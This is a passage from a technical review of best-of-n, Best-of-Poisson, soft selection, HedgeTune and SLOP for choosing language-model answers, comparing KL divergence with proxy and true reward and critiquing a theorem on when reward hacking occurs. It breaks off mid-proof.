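| 2 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.495 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 1.315 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 3.605 | 3.615 |

With the same computation, Best-of-Poisson selects lower-scoring answers on average than best-of-n. The best of n answers has an average percentile of n/(n+1), and each additional candidate raises this by less than the one before. Drawing five answers for one prompt and fifteen for another therefore gives a lower average percentile than drawing ten for both.

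### Why it nearly matches the tilted distribution

When the proxy reward is the percentile, the tilted distribution has the density

β·e^(βu)/(e^β − 1)

The tilted distribution's density is an exponential in u, and the Best-of-Poisson density is an exponential in u multiplied by 1 + μu. Near the top of the range, where most selected answers lie, this factor changes slowly and steepens the curve about as much as adding 1 to μ would. A tilted distribution with β slightly above μ + 1 therefore fits Best-of-Poisson closely. The tilted distribution with the same mean as Best-of-Poisson has β = 4.08 at μ = 3 and β = 10.12 at μ = 9.

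Best-of-n has a power of u instead of an exponential. Here are the three densities when each has a mean percentile of 0.75.

| Percentile u | Best-of-3 | Best-of-Poisson, μ = 2.56 | Tilted, β = 3.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.70 |

Compared with the optimum, best-of-3 returns too many answers from the upper middle of the range and too few from both ends. Best-of-Poisson corrects most of this because it sometimes draws a single answer, which can come from anywhere in the range, and sometimes six or seven, which makes a very high percentile likely.

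Khalaf and colleagues measured how close the match is by finding, for many values of μ, the tilted distribution with the same expected proxy reward and subtracting its KL divergence from that of Best-of-Poisson. They report a difference of at most 0.007 nats, a limit they found numerically and did not prove.

The true maximum appears to be about ten times smaller than the 7 × 10⁻³ given in the paper's text. Solving the same equations gives a gap of 0.00066 nats at μ = 3 and 0.00064 at μ = 4, with a peak just under 0.0007 between them. The vertical axis of the paper's plot ends at 0.001, so the 7 × 10⁻³ may be a slip for 7 × 10⁻⁴. For large μ the gap shrinks roughly as 1/(2μ⁴), and at μ = 9 it is about 0.0001.

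This gap is also the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution itself. The logarithm of the tilted density is a constant plus β·u, so its average is the same under any two distributions with the same mean percentile. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates the tilted distribution with far fewer candidates than soft best-of-n. At β = 10, it gets closer with an average of ten candidates than soft best-of-n does with 100, for which the divergence was about 0.0004 nats. (The two figures measure the divergence in opposite directions, but this matters little for distributions so close together.)

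### An exact version

The small gap that remains comes from the extra draw. Another way to avoid a count of zero is to redraw k until it is at least 1, then draw exactly k answers. The count then follows a truncated Poisson distribution. Geyer (2025), in *Lower-Truncated Poisson and Negative Binomial Distributions*, works out the general case, where the count must exceed a chosen whole number.

With a minimum of 1, the best answer has a percentile of at most u with probability

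Σₖ≥₁ (μu)ᵏ/k! ÷ (e^μ − 1) = (e^(μu) − 1)/(e^μ − 1)

The density is μ·e^(μu)/(e^μ − 1), which is exactly the tilted distribution with β = μ if the reference model's scores have no ties. Sampling from the tilted distribution token by token takes too much computation to be practical, but a program can sample a tilt by percentile exactly by drawing a suitable random number of whole answers and keeping the best.

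The average number of draws is β/(1 − e^(−β)), the same as for accepting or rejecting whole answers one at a time, but here the program only has to find the highest-scoring candidate, without computing any percentiles. It also chooses the number of candidates first, so it can generate them all in parallel.

To reach the same proxy reward as Best-of-Poisson at μ = 3, the exact version needs 4.15 draws on average instead of 4. The two are nearly interchangeable in practice. The exact version is mainly useful for explaining why a Poisson count works. The terms of the exponential series are proportional to the probabilities of the different counts.

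### How much it improves on best-of-n

Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.0007 nats of the optimum, but this may be only a small improvement over best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues note that earlier work had already argued that best-of-n is almost optimal in this trade-off. The next table shows how far each method's KL divergence exceeds the minimum for the same expected proxy reward.

| n | Proxy reward | Minimum KL | Excess, best-of-n | Excess, Best-of-Poisson | Average draws, Best-of-Poisson |
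|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.173 | 0.0205 | 0.0002 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.409 | 0.0233 | 0.0006 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.617 | 0.0194 | 0.0007 | 4.67 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.303 | 0.0057 | 0.0001 | 9.87 |

The divergence of best-of-n exceeds the minimum by at most about 0.023 nats, at n = 3. By n = 9 the excess is below 0.006 nats, or 0.4 percent of the total divergence, and for large n it shrinks roughly as 1/(2n²). Best-of-Poisson removes nearly all of this excess, which is a real but small improvement.

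Best-of-Poisson also takes more computation. Khalaf and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but matching the proxy reward of best-of-3 takes 19 percent more draws on average, and matching best-of-9 takes about 10 percent more. A developer with limited computation would usually do better with a fixed n. A developer who needs the lowest possible divergence for a given proxy reward might accept the extra draws, mostly at small n, where the reduction is a noticeable share of the total divergence.

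### True reward cannot exceed that of the best fixed n

So far the comparison has involved only the proxy reward, but hedging is supposed to protect the true reward. Here a simple argument limits what Best-of-Poisson can do. Once the program has drawn k, the rest of the procedure is ordinary best-of-n with n = k + 1. If V(n) is the expected true reward of best-of-n, the expected true reward of Best-of-Poisson is therefore

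Σₖ e^(−μ)·(μᵏ/k!)·V(k+1)

This is a weighted average of V(1), V(2), V(3) and so on, and an average cannot be higher than the largest value in it. So no choice of μ gives a higher expected true reward than the best fixed n, however the true reward depends on the proxy. Averaging over prompts doesn't change this, because the count has the same distribution for every prompt.

The argument also applies to the distribution tilted by percentile, since the exact version shows that it too is best-of-n with a random count. This distribution is optimal for the proxy reward at a given divergence, but the best fixed n always does at least as well on true reward. The argument doesn't extend to tilts by raw score, or to soft best-of-n, which sometimes returns a candidate other than the top scorer.

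In the worked example, where true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero, best-of-12 and best-of-13 both reach an expected true reward of 0.679. Best-of-Poisson does best at μ = 12.4, an average of 13.4 draws, where it reaches 0.667. The tilted distribution reaches at most 0.666. The differences are small because V(n) is fairly flat near its peak, so drawing somewhat more or fewer candidates than the best number reduces expected true reward only a little.

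If we instead set Best-of-Poisson to the same proxy reward as best-of-12, its KL divergence is 0.003 nats lower, but its true reward is only 0.667. Judging by the density table, this is probably because the most efficient distribution for a given proxy reward puts more weight on the very top of the range, where the reward model is wrong in this example. About 12.1 percent of the answers that Best-of-Poisson returns come from the top one percent of the reference model's output, compared with 11.4 percent for best-of-12, so it can return more misranked answers despite its lower KL divergence.

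The limit applies only to the best fixed n. A developer whose n is well past the peak can do slightly better with a random count, because some requests get fewer candidates and the gain on those outweighs the loss on requests that get more. With an average of 100 draws, Best-of-Poisson has an expected true reward of 0.270 in this example, against 0.268 for best-of-100. This difference is tiny compared with the gain from reducing the number of candidates to 12. Best-of-Poisson needs a well-chosen μ just as best-of-n needs a well-chosen n, so HedgeTune covers both. In the AlpacaFarm runs by Khalaf and colleagues where hacking occurred, both methods had a hacking threshold.

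### What a continuous setting is for

In their slides, Khalaf and colleagues say they randomize n to control the KL divergence continuously. Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires a new training run for each divergence penalty, but with Best-of-Poisson a developer can change the strength of selection from one request to the next.

This matters most when selection is weak. Suppose a developer wants to keep the divergence below 0.1 nats. Best-of-2 exceeds the limit at 0.193, and best-of-1 does no selection. Best-of-Poisson with μ = 0.96 just meets the limit and raises the average percentile from 0.5 to 0.628. For large n the benefit nearly disappears, because going from 50 candidates to 51 changes the divergence by only about 0.02 nats.

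A weighted coin toss to decide between drawing one candidate and drawing two would also give continuous control. To match the proxy reward of Best-of-Poisson at μ = 1, which is 0.632, the program would draw two candidates with probability 0.79 and one otherwise. The divergence would be 0.113 nats instead of 0.107, and the average number of draws would be 1.79 instead of 2. Fine control is therefore possible without the Poisson distribution, which brings the divergence very close to the minimum but takes slightly more computation.

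### Percentiles and raw scores

Best-of-Poisson nearly matches the tilted distribution when rewards are expressed as percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform proxy rewards loses little generality, because any continuous reward can be converted to percentiles. That holds for Best-of-Poisson, which uses only the ranking, but the tilted distribution depends on the scale of the rewards, so a method that is near-optimal for percentiles isn't necessarily near-optimal for raw scores.

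Suppose raw scores follow a standard normal distribution. At μ = 3, Best-of-Poisson raises the average raw score from 0 to 0.945, with a divergence of 0.495 nats. Tilting by the raw score shifts the distribution up by β, with a divergence of β²/2. It therefore reaches the same average with a divergence of 0.446 nats. The gap of 0.049 nats is more than 70 times the gap when scores are measured as percentiles.

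The difference is much larger when high scores are rare. On the worst-case prompt for soft best-of-n, tilting by raw score at β = 10 returns a one-in-22,000 answer half the time. Best-of-Poisson would need about 15,000 draws on average to return that answer as often. Best-of-Poisson cannot make any answer more than μ + 1 times as likely as it is under the reference model, because an answer must be among the candidates to be chosen.

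Khalaf and colleagues claim that Best-of-Poisson approximates reinforcement learning from human feedback at inference time, but this holds if the training objective uses percentiles within each prompt. Training normally uses the reward model's raw scores, in which case the two methods treat prompts differently. If all the answers to a prompt have nearly the same score, a policy trained on raw scores stays close to the reference model, while Best-of-Poisson selects as sharply as it does on any other prompt.

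### Variable numbers of candidates

A fixed n is easy to schedule because a server can reserve the same memory for each request and generate all n answers in one batch. Best-of-Poisson varies the count, with a standard deviation of √μ. At μ = 9, requests average ten answers, but about 5 percent need five or fewer and about 4 percent need 16 or more. If the hardware can generate only ten answers at a time, 41 percent of requests would need a second round, and those users would wait roughly twice as long.

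The varying number of candidates is less of a problem on busy servers. The program draws each count before generating any answers, and the counts are independent, so they largely average out over many requests. For 100 requests at μ = 9, the total number of answers has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30, or 3 percent. A server that pools candidates from different requests can plan its total load almost as well as with a fixed n, though the delay for any single user still varies.

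A developer could limit the delay by capping the count, for example by treating every k above 15 as 15. The method would still be best-of-n with a random count, so the limit on its true reward would still apply, but the formulas for the density, mean and divergence would no longer be exact. At μ = 9, this cap would affect only about 2 percent of requests.

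## Choosing the setting from labelled examples: HedgeTune and later methods

Best-of-n requires choosing n, Best-of-Poisson requires choosing μ, and soft best-of-n requires choosing both n and β. The proxy reward cannot guide these choices, because it rises as any of these settings increases. Khalaf and colleagues published HedgeTune together with Best-of-Poisson. HedgeTune chooses the setting in five steps, using answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.

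1. Collect answers from the reference model and record both scores for each.
2. Convert each proxy score to a percentile.
3. For a trial value of the setting, estimate the slope of expected true reward, meaning how fast it would change if the setting rose slightly.
4. Find the value at which the slope is zero. Bisection does this by starting with one value where the slope is positive and a larger one where it is negative, testing the midpoint, and keeping the half in which the sign changes.
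5. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

The procedure needs no access to the language model after step 1. Khalaf and colleagues argue that for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, at most one value has zero slope, so bisection cannot converge to the wrong one.

### The slope as an average

Let θ stand for the setting and p_θ(u) for the density of the selected percentile. As before, Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. Expected true reward is the integral of Q(u)·p_θ(u), and only p_θ depends on θ. Since the derivative of p_θ equals p_θ times the derivative of its logarithm, the slope is

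V′(θ) = E[Q(u)·ψ(u, θ)], with ψ(u, θ) = ∂ ln p_θ(u)/∂θ

where u comes from the selected distribution. Statisticians call ψ the score function, though it has nothing to do with the reward model's scores. It is positive at percentiles that become more likely when θ rises and negative at those that become less likely. Its average is zero, because the total probability stays at 1. The slope is therefore positive if the percentiles that gain probability have higher true reward than those that lose it.

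HedgeTune estimates the slope from M labelled answers by averaging true reward × ψ × p_θ over them. The factor p_θ is needed because the answers come from the reference model, not from the selected distribution.

For best-of-n, ln p = ln n + (n−1)·ln u, so ψ = 1/n + ln u. Setting the slope to zero gives

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

Here ψ changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.92 at n = 12. Increasing n slightly from 12 makes answers above the 92nd percentile more likely and those below it less likely.

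For Best-of-Poisson, the density (1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1−u)) gives the condition

E[Q(u)·(u − 1 + u/(1 + μu))] = 0

with u drawn from the Best-of-Poisson distribution at that μ.

### The condition for soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n has no simple density, so the derivation starts from a single pool of candidates. If candidate i has percentile uᵢ and winning probability pᵢ, raising β changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ·(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average percentile weighted by the winning probabilities. The pool's expected true reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and percentile within that pool. Averaging over pools gives the condition in the appendix by Khalaf and colleagues:

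E over pools of [Cov(true reward, percentile | pool)] = 0

Suppose a pool holds answers at percentiles 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, and true reward follows the running example, in which it peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The four true rewards are 0.00, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.30. At β = 2 the covariance is 0.020, so a higher β would help. At β = 5 it is almost exactly zero, and at β = 10 it is −0.010, because raising β further moves probability to the fourth answer mainly from the second and third, which are both better. The pool's expected true reward is 0.49, 0.52 and 0.49 at these three values of β. HedgeTune looks for the β at which the average covariance over many such pools is zero. It draws a large number of pools and computes the covariance in each for every trial β.

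The main text of the paper gives a different condition, which uses the covariance between true reward and percentile under the overall output distribution. By the law of total covariance, this equals the average covariance within pools plus the covariance, across pools, between average reward and average percentile. The second term comes from chance differences in the candidates the model wrote, not from β.

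With one candidate, changing β has no effect, and the covariance within the pool is correctly zero. The printed expression instead gives 0.068 in the running example, which would mean that a higher β helps. The error shrinks toward zero as the number of candidates grows. At n = 100, the printed condition gives a best β of about 13.9 instead of the correct 14.4, which lowers the true reward by only about 0.0001. The appendix version is still preferable because it is no harder to compute.

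The pseudocode for soft best-of-n has another mistake. It draws one winner from each pool according to the winning probabilities, then multiplies that winner's contribution by its winning probability, so likely winners count too heavily. The numbered procedure in the appendix avoids this by summing over all the candidates in the pool.

### Solving the running example

In the example, the true reward at percentile u is u¹²·(1−u)/C. The integral in the condition for best-of-n has a closed form, and the slope is

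V′(n) = (1/C)·[12/(n+12)² − 13/(n+13)²]

The slope is zero when (n+13)/(n+12) = √(13/12), which gives the peak found earlier, n = √156, or about 12.49. Bisection finds the same value, starting from n = 1, where the slope is positive, and n = 100, where it is negative. The slope is negative at the midpoint, 50.5, and then at 25.75 and 13.4, but positive at 7.2. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.1 wide.

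The other rules have no closed-form root, so the values below are numerical solutions of their conditions. The last row is the limit of soft best-of-n as the number of candidates grows.

| Selection rule | Best setting | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 12 or 13 | 0.679 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 12.4 | 0.667 |
| Soft best-of-100 | β = 14.4 | 0.672 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 13.5 | 0.666 |

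The best results differ by at most 0.014, so in this example the choice of rule matters much less than the setting. Best-of-100 reaches only 0.268. A developer committed to drawing 100 candidates can recover almost all of the loss by using soft selection at β = 14.4, but drawing 12 and taking the top-scoring one does slightly better with about an eighth of the computation.

Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune found the exact peak for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson in this example. They describe finding it for soft best-of-n as much more challenging. Their single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and standard estimates of its density made the calculation numerically unstable. The covariance condition needs no density, but it has random error from the simulated pools. Using the same pools for every trial β helps, because otherwise the estimated slope jumps between trials and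 bisection can follow a false change of sign.

### Where the true scores come from

People use reward models because true scores are too expensive or too slow to obtain for every answer. If true scores were available at run time, a program could rank the candidates by them and would not need to hedge. HedgeTune therefore makes sense only if a developer can obtain true scores once and then reuse the setting for many requests. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a larger reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

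Calibration then protects against disagreements between the reward model and the judge, but not against faults they share. If both score long answers too highly, for example, the estimated true reward will keep rising as the selected answers get longer, and HedgeTune will recommend a setting that is too sharp.

Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to label, because a program can check each one against a reference solution or a set of tests. One reference solution is then enough to label any number of answers to the same problem.

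The experiments by Khalaf and colleagues had far more labels than most developers would. One used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the other used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all, with a reward model standing in for the true judge. The experiments show that a good setting exists and can be found when labels are plentiful, but they do not show how well the procedure works with a few hundred labels.

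### Few labels at the top

When selection is strong, the weights p_θ make the estimate depend mostly on the few labelled answers with the highest scores. Of 1,000 labelled answers to a prompt, only about ten are in the top one percent. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. For best-of-n with M labelled answers, it is M·(2n−1)/n². With M = 1,000, it is about 160 at n = 12 but only about 20 at n = 100.

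A rough estimate of the peak is often good enough. In the running example, any n from 9 to 17 comes within 0.02 of the best expected true reward.

Gui, Shao and colleagues show how uncertain the best n can be on real data. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model from the Tulu 3 family. An exact calculation from the ranks put the best n at 68. When they first estimated the curve Q(u), using different amounts of smoothing, the estimates of the best n ranged from 6 to 45. However, there was hardly any peak to locate, because correctness at 256 candidates was only about half a percentage point below the peak, a difference that could be chance. When they showed the reward model only the answer, without the question, correctness fell by 6 points between 4 and 256 candidates, and all the smoothed estimates gave a best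 n of 3 or 4.

More labels cannot show what happens when n exceeds the size of the largest labelled pool. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of answers are all worthless and the reward model otherwise works well. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can lower the expected true reward of best-of-32 by at most 0.03, which is easy to miss, but it can lower that of best-of-1,000 by up to 0.63. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that no curve measured up to some n rules out a later decline. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve past the size of the labelled pools.

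### One setting for every prompt

HedgeTune returns a single setting, although reward models are more reliable on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of all prompts behave like the running example, while on the other half true reward equals the percentile, so that more candidates always help. The best single n is then 15, with an average true reward of 0.806. Using 12 candidates on the first half and 100 on the second would raise the average to 0.835. Choosing a separate setting for each prompt would require labels for each prompt, which the method is meant to avoid, but a developer might be able to tune separate settings for a few recognizable categories, such as code and mathematics.

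Even with a single setting, a developer has to compute the percentiles within each prompt, because selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The printed algorithm takes one list of score pairs and does not record which prompt each pair came from, which is harmless in the single-prompt experiment. But if a developer pools answers from many prompts before ranking them, an ordinary answer to an easy prompt can land in the top percentile, and the estimated curve then reflects differences between prompts as well as the quality of selection.

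### When the model changes

Changing the language model, reward model or prompts can move the peak, so a setting calibrated on one language model's answers could be badly wrong for another's. The clearest evidence comes from the code-generation benchmark on which Gui, Shao and colleagues found reward models failing. Of 32 answers from Llama-3-8B, the four that the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average. For Claude 3 Haiku's answers to the same problems, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average. With 32 candidates, correctness was 1.1 points below its peak for Llama and 17.8 points below for Claude. The five other reward models that failed on this benchmark also did well on answers from some language models and badly on answers from others.

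Theory also suggests calibrating again when the reward model changes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses soft selection in a simplified model that can be solved mathematically. With 50 candidates, the error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, and that temperature is higher when the reward model is further from the truth. If a better reward model replaces the old one, the old setting will therefore probably be too cautious.

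### Grid search as the plain alternative

A developer with labelled answers can estimate the expected true reward directly at a list of settings and pick the setting with the highest estimate. This is just as easy as using a root-finder, so the root-finder isn't needed. Khalaf and colleagues mention ordinary hyperparameter search as the fallback when the true reward is unavailable but preference data is available.

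For best-of-n, a single labelled pool gives an unbiased estimate at every n up to the pool's size. Sort the K labelled answers by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. If a program picked n of them at random, the answer in position j would win with probability

C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is because the other n−1 answers must all come from the j−1 below it. With four labelled answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying each by the answer's true reward and adding up gives the estimate, with no simulation and no smoothing.

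Gui, Shao and colleagues tested this approach on their 65 combinations of task and reward model, each with pools of 32 answers. They split the prompts into two halves, chose the setting on one half, measured its effect on the other, and then swapped the halves. Using the same prompts for both steps would overstate the chosen setting's advantage on average, because picking the setting with the best estimate is also subject to the winner's curse.

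They compared two rules. The first kept all 32 candidates unless the four highest-scoring answers were worse than average, in which case it lowered n to the best value on a short list. The second used soft best-of-32 on percentiles, with β chosen from 11 values between 0 and 64. It converts scores to percentiles as HedgeTune does, but compares the β values directly instead of using a root-finder.

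| Gain in correctness over best-of-32 | Lower n where needed | Soft, best β |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| The six with faulty top scores | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the six faulty combinations. Over all 65 combinations, the 95 percent interval for soft selection just includes zero. Lowering n did as well as softening the selection, and it also saves computation. There was no comparison with HedgeTune's root-finder, but it seems unlikely to add anything here, because checking a dozen settings takes almost no time once the labels exist. Grid search also works when the curve has several peaks, whereas bisection can return a lower one.

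### SLOP: changing the score as well as the sharpness

HedgeTune can only adjust how strongly the choice of answer follows the reward model's ranking. If the ranking is poor, the best setting can only ignore it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses the labelled answers to improve the score itself, by combining several models and fitting a weight for each.

They begin with one reward model and add a second setting, α, to the usual objective. The aim is to maximize

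E[β·r(y) + (α − 1)·ln p(y)] − KL(π‖p)

where p is the reference model, and the solution is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α·exp(β·r(y))

At α = 1 this is the tilted distribution. The new setting, α, acts as an inverse temperature on the reference model. If the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then α = 2 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 before the reward has any effect. With α = 0 all three are equally likely, and a negative α favours the answers that are least likely under the reference model. β can also be negative, which reverses the reward model's ranking.

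Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum, α·ln p(y) + β·r(y), and nothing limits the sum to two terms. The general version has any number of models, each contributing a score s(y), which is a log-probability for a language model and a reward for a reward model:

π(y) ∝ exp(ω₁·s₁(y) + … + ω_m·s_m(y))

Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Wang and colleagues drop both restrictions, so that large weights can sharpen the distribution, and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

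Sampling works as in soft best-of-n. The program draws n candidates from the reference model, which is model 1, and picks one with probability proportional to

exp(ω₁·s₁ + … + ω_m·s_m − s₁)

It subtracts s₁ because the candidates come from model 1, which has therefore already influenced the pool once. A variant called hard selection returns the candidate with the highest weighted score instead.

### Fitting the weights

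To fit the weights, a developer takes a small set of prompts, draws n candidates for each, and records each candidate's true reward and its score from every reward model. All the weights start at 1. At each step, the program computes every candidate's probability of being chosen from its pool and the average true reward that results, then adjusts the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest. The language models and reward models do not change, and true rewards are no longer needed once the weights are fitted.

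As a model's weight changes, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and that model's score within each pool, averaged over pools. This is the appendix condition for soft best-of-n, with one covariance for each model. Unlike HedgeTune, the procedure uses raw scores from actual pools, so it needs no percentiles. In their workshop poster, Wang and colleagues describe the version with α fixed at 1 and β kept at or above zero as basically HedgeTune.

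Sometimes no finite set of weights is best. Suppose a single model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every calibration question. Doubling its weight then always raises expected true reward, so the weight grows without limit. If the model is right on some questions and wrong on others, very large weights also make its wrong answers certain, and an intermediate weight can be best. Wang and colleagues can keep the weights finite by subtracting a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

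They also calculate how much combining several reward models can improve accuracy. In their example, each question has two possible answers, and each model's margin in favour of the right answer follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One model is right 84 percent of the time. Four equally weighted models with independent errors are right 97.7 percent of the time when the program picks the answer with the higher total score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right 89.7 percent of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92.1 percent. Adding another reward model trained on the same data may therefore help very little.

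### A test with a deliberately faulty reward model

The test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, isolates the effect of the weights. Wang and colleagues used the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B as the reference and made an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. They fitted α and β on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041. Each answer is a single letter, so they could compute the combined distribution exactly, with no error from a limited number of candidates.

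Sampling from the reference model alone was right 63.4 percent of the time, and always taking its most likely answer was right 66.1 percent of the time. Following the reward model alone worked well only when it was accurate. Combining the two models generally worked better than using either alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell to about 40 percent, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions, the version equivalent to HedgeTune set β to zero and returned to the reference model. The full version kept improving as accuracy fell further, because a reward model that is usually wrong helps to rule answers out, and a negative β uses that information. The case is artificial, since developers seldom deploy a reward model that does worse than chance, but Gui, Shao and colleagues found some reward models for which the programs they scored highest were worse than average.

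### Results on mathematics problems

The main language-model test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues combined four small language models, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini, with no separate reward model. Each model served in turn as the reference model and generated up to 200 answers per problem. All four then scored every answer by its log-probability divided by its length in tokens. Wang and colleagues fitted the four weights on 200 problems and tested them on the remaining 1,119.

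The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200. The baseline is best-of-n using whichever of the four individual scores or their sum did best for that reference model.

| Reference model | No selection | Strongest best-of-n | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
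| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The baseline, best-of-n with a well-chosen score, achieves most of the improvement over no selection. SLOP with sampling adds a point or less for the three weaker models, and hard selection adds between 1.4 and 3.4 points. For Phi-3.5-mini, both do slightly worse than the baseline. With 1,119 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 65 percent is about 1.4 points. Comparisons on the same problems are more precise than that, but the smallest differences could still be chance. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the best of several scores for each reference model, and a developer would have needed labels to choose that score.

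Hard selection, which is ordinary best-of-n applied to the weighted score, beat sampling for all four reference models. The gains in this experiment therefore come from a better score, not from softer selection.

Much of that better score comes from one model, Phi-3.5-mini. Its weight was 33.9 when Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers and 35.0 when Qwen2-1.5B did, while the next largest weights were 10.2 and 1.9. In effect, a strong model was choosing among a weak model's answers. A single unselected answer from Phi-3.5-mini was right 81.5 percent of the time, which is higher than any method's average accuracy with the three weaker models. Someone able to run Phi-3.5-mini would therefore do better to let it write the answers. The experiment is more useful for showing that the weights can be fitted than as a recipe for this task.

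If the log-probabilities are divided by length, the output also no longer approaches the SLOP distribution as n grows, because subtracting s₁ corrects for the origin of the candidates only if s₁ is the full log-probability. This probably does little harm in practice, since the fitting procedure maximizes the accuracy of the selection rule as used, whatever distribution that rule approximates.

Wang and colleagues also tried calculating the weights from only the average and covariance of the score differences between right and wrong answers, which avoids step-by-step fitting but still needs the labels. With three of the reference models, this came within about 1.5 points of sampling with fitted weights, but with Gemma-3-1B it reached 43.4 percent, no better than no selection. This is probably because the formula inverts the covariance matrix, which was close to singular in that case, so small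 errors in the estimates became large errors in the weights. Setting all four weights to 1 gave 55.5 percent with Gemma-3-1B and 56.0 percent with Qwen2-1.5B, both well below the results with fitted weights.

Labelling took little effort because a program could check each final number against a reference solution, so 200 solutions were enough to label up to 40,000 answers. For a goal such as helpfulness, someone would have to judge each answer separately. The weights also need fitting again whenever the reference model changes. For example, the weight on Gemma-3-1B's own score was near zero when Gemma wrote the answers, but −9.4 when Qwen2-1.5B wrote them. Like HedgeTune, SLOP uses the same weights for every prompt. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, by Khattar and colleagues, applied shared weights of this kind to robot control, with mixed results.

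## Does true reward have a single peak?

HedgeTune's search for a zero slope is safe only if expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection sharpens. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their Theorem 1, which states that this is so for any bounded true reward. The theorem is false as stated, but it holds for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson if the true reward meets one extra condition.

### The theorem and the four shapes

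As before, p_θ(u) is the density of the selected percentile at setting θ, and ψ(u, θ) is the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ. The theorem has three conditions.

1. A higher setting favours higher percentiles, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u. This is strict total positivity of order 2. For best-of-n, going from 10 candidates to 20 multiplies the density at u by 2u¹⁰, which rises from 0 to 2.
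2. At each setting, ψ is continuous and rises with u. For best-of-n it is 1/n + ln u.
3. The true reward is bounded and never negative. The second part costs nothing, since adding a constant to every true reward doesn't move the peak.

Best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the distribution tilted by percentile all meet the first two conditions. If the theorem held, expected true reward could take only four shapes. Khalaf and colleagues give a test for telling them apart. It uses a function Q, which gives the average true reward at each percentile, and checks the slope of Q at the lowest and highest percentiles.

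| Name | Expected true reward as selection sharpens | Slope of Q at u = 0 | Slope of Q at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

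In machine learning, "grokking" is when a network suddenly starts to generalize after a long period of poor results. In reward grokking, true reward falls and then rises as the number of candidates grows. This can happen when a reward model is unreliable in general but recognizes the very best answers. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers scored below the 60th percentile or above the 95th, and 0 in between. Expected true reward falls from 0.65 with one candidate to 0.30 with five, then climbs to 0.92 with 50. A developer who tried only a handful of candidates would conclude that selection lowers true reward.

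Khalaf and colleagues titled the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" and also call the rise and fall inevitable in their conference abstract. Even a correct proof of the theorem would not show that. The theorem only limits how often the curve can turn, and monotonic improvement is one of the four shapes it allows.

### The gap in the proof

The proof takes four steps.

1. Write the slope of expected true reward as the average of h_θ(u) = Q(u)·ψ(u, θ) under p_θ.
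2. At any one setting, ψ rises with u and averages zero, so it is negative up to some percentile and positive above it. Since Q is never negative, h_θ also changes sign at most once, from negative to positive.
3. Apply the variation-diminishing theorem of the mathematician Samuel Karlin. If a function changes sign once, its average under p_θ changes sign at most once as θ varies, provided that the first condition holds.
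4. Conclude that the slope changes sign at most once, so the curve has at most one turning point.

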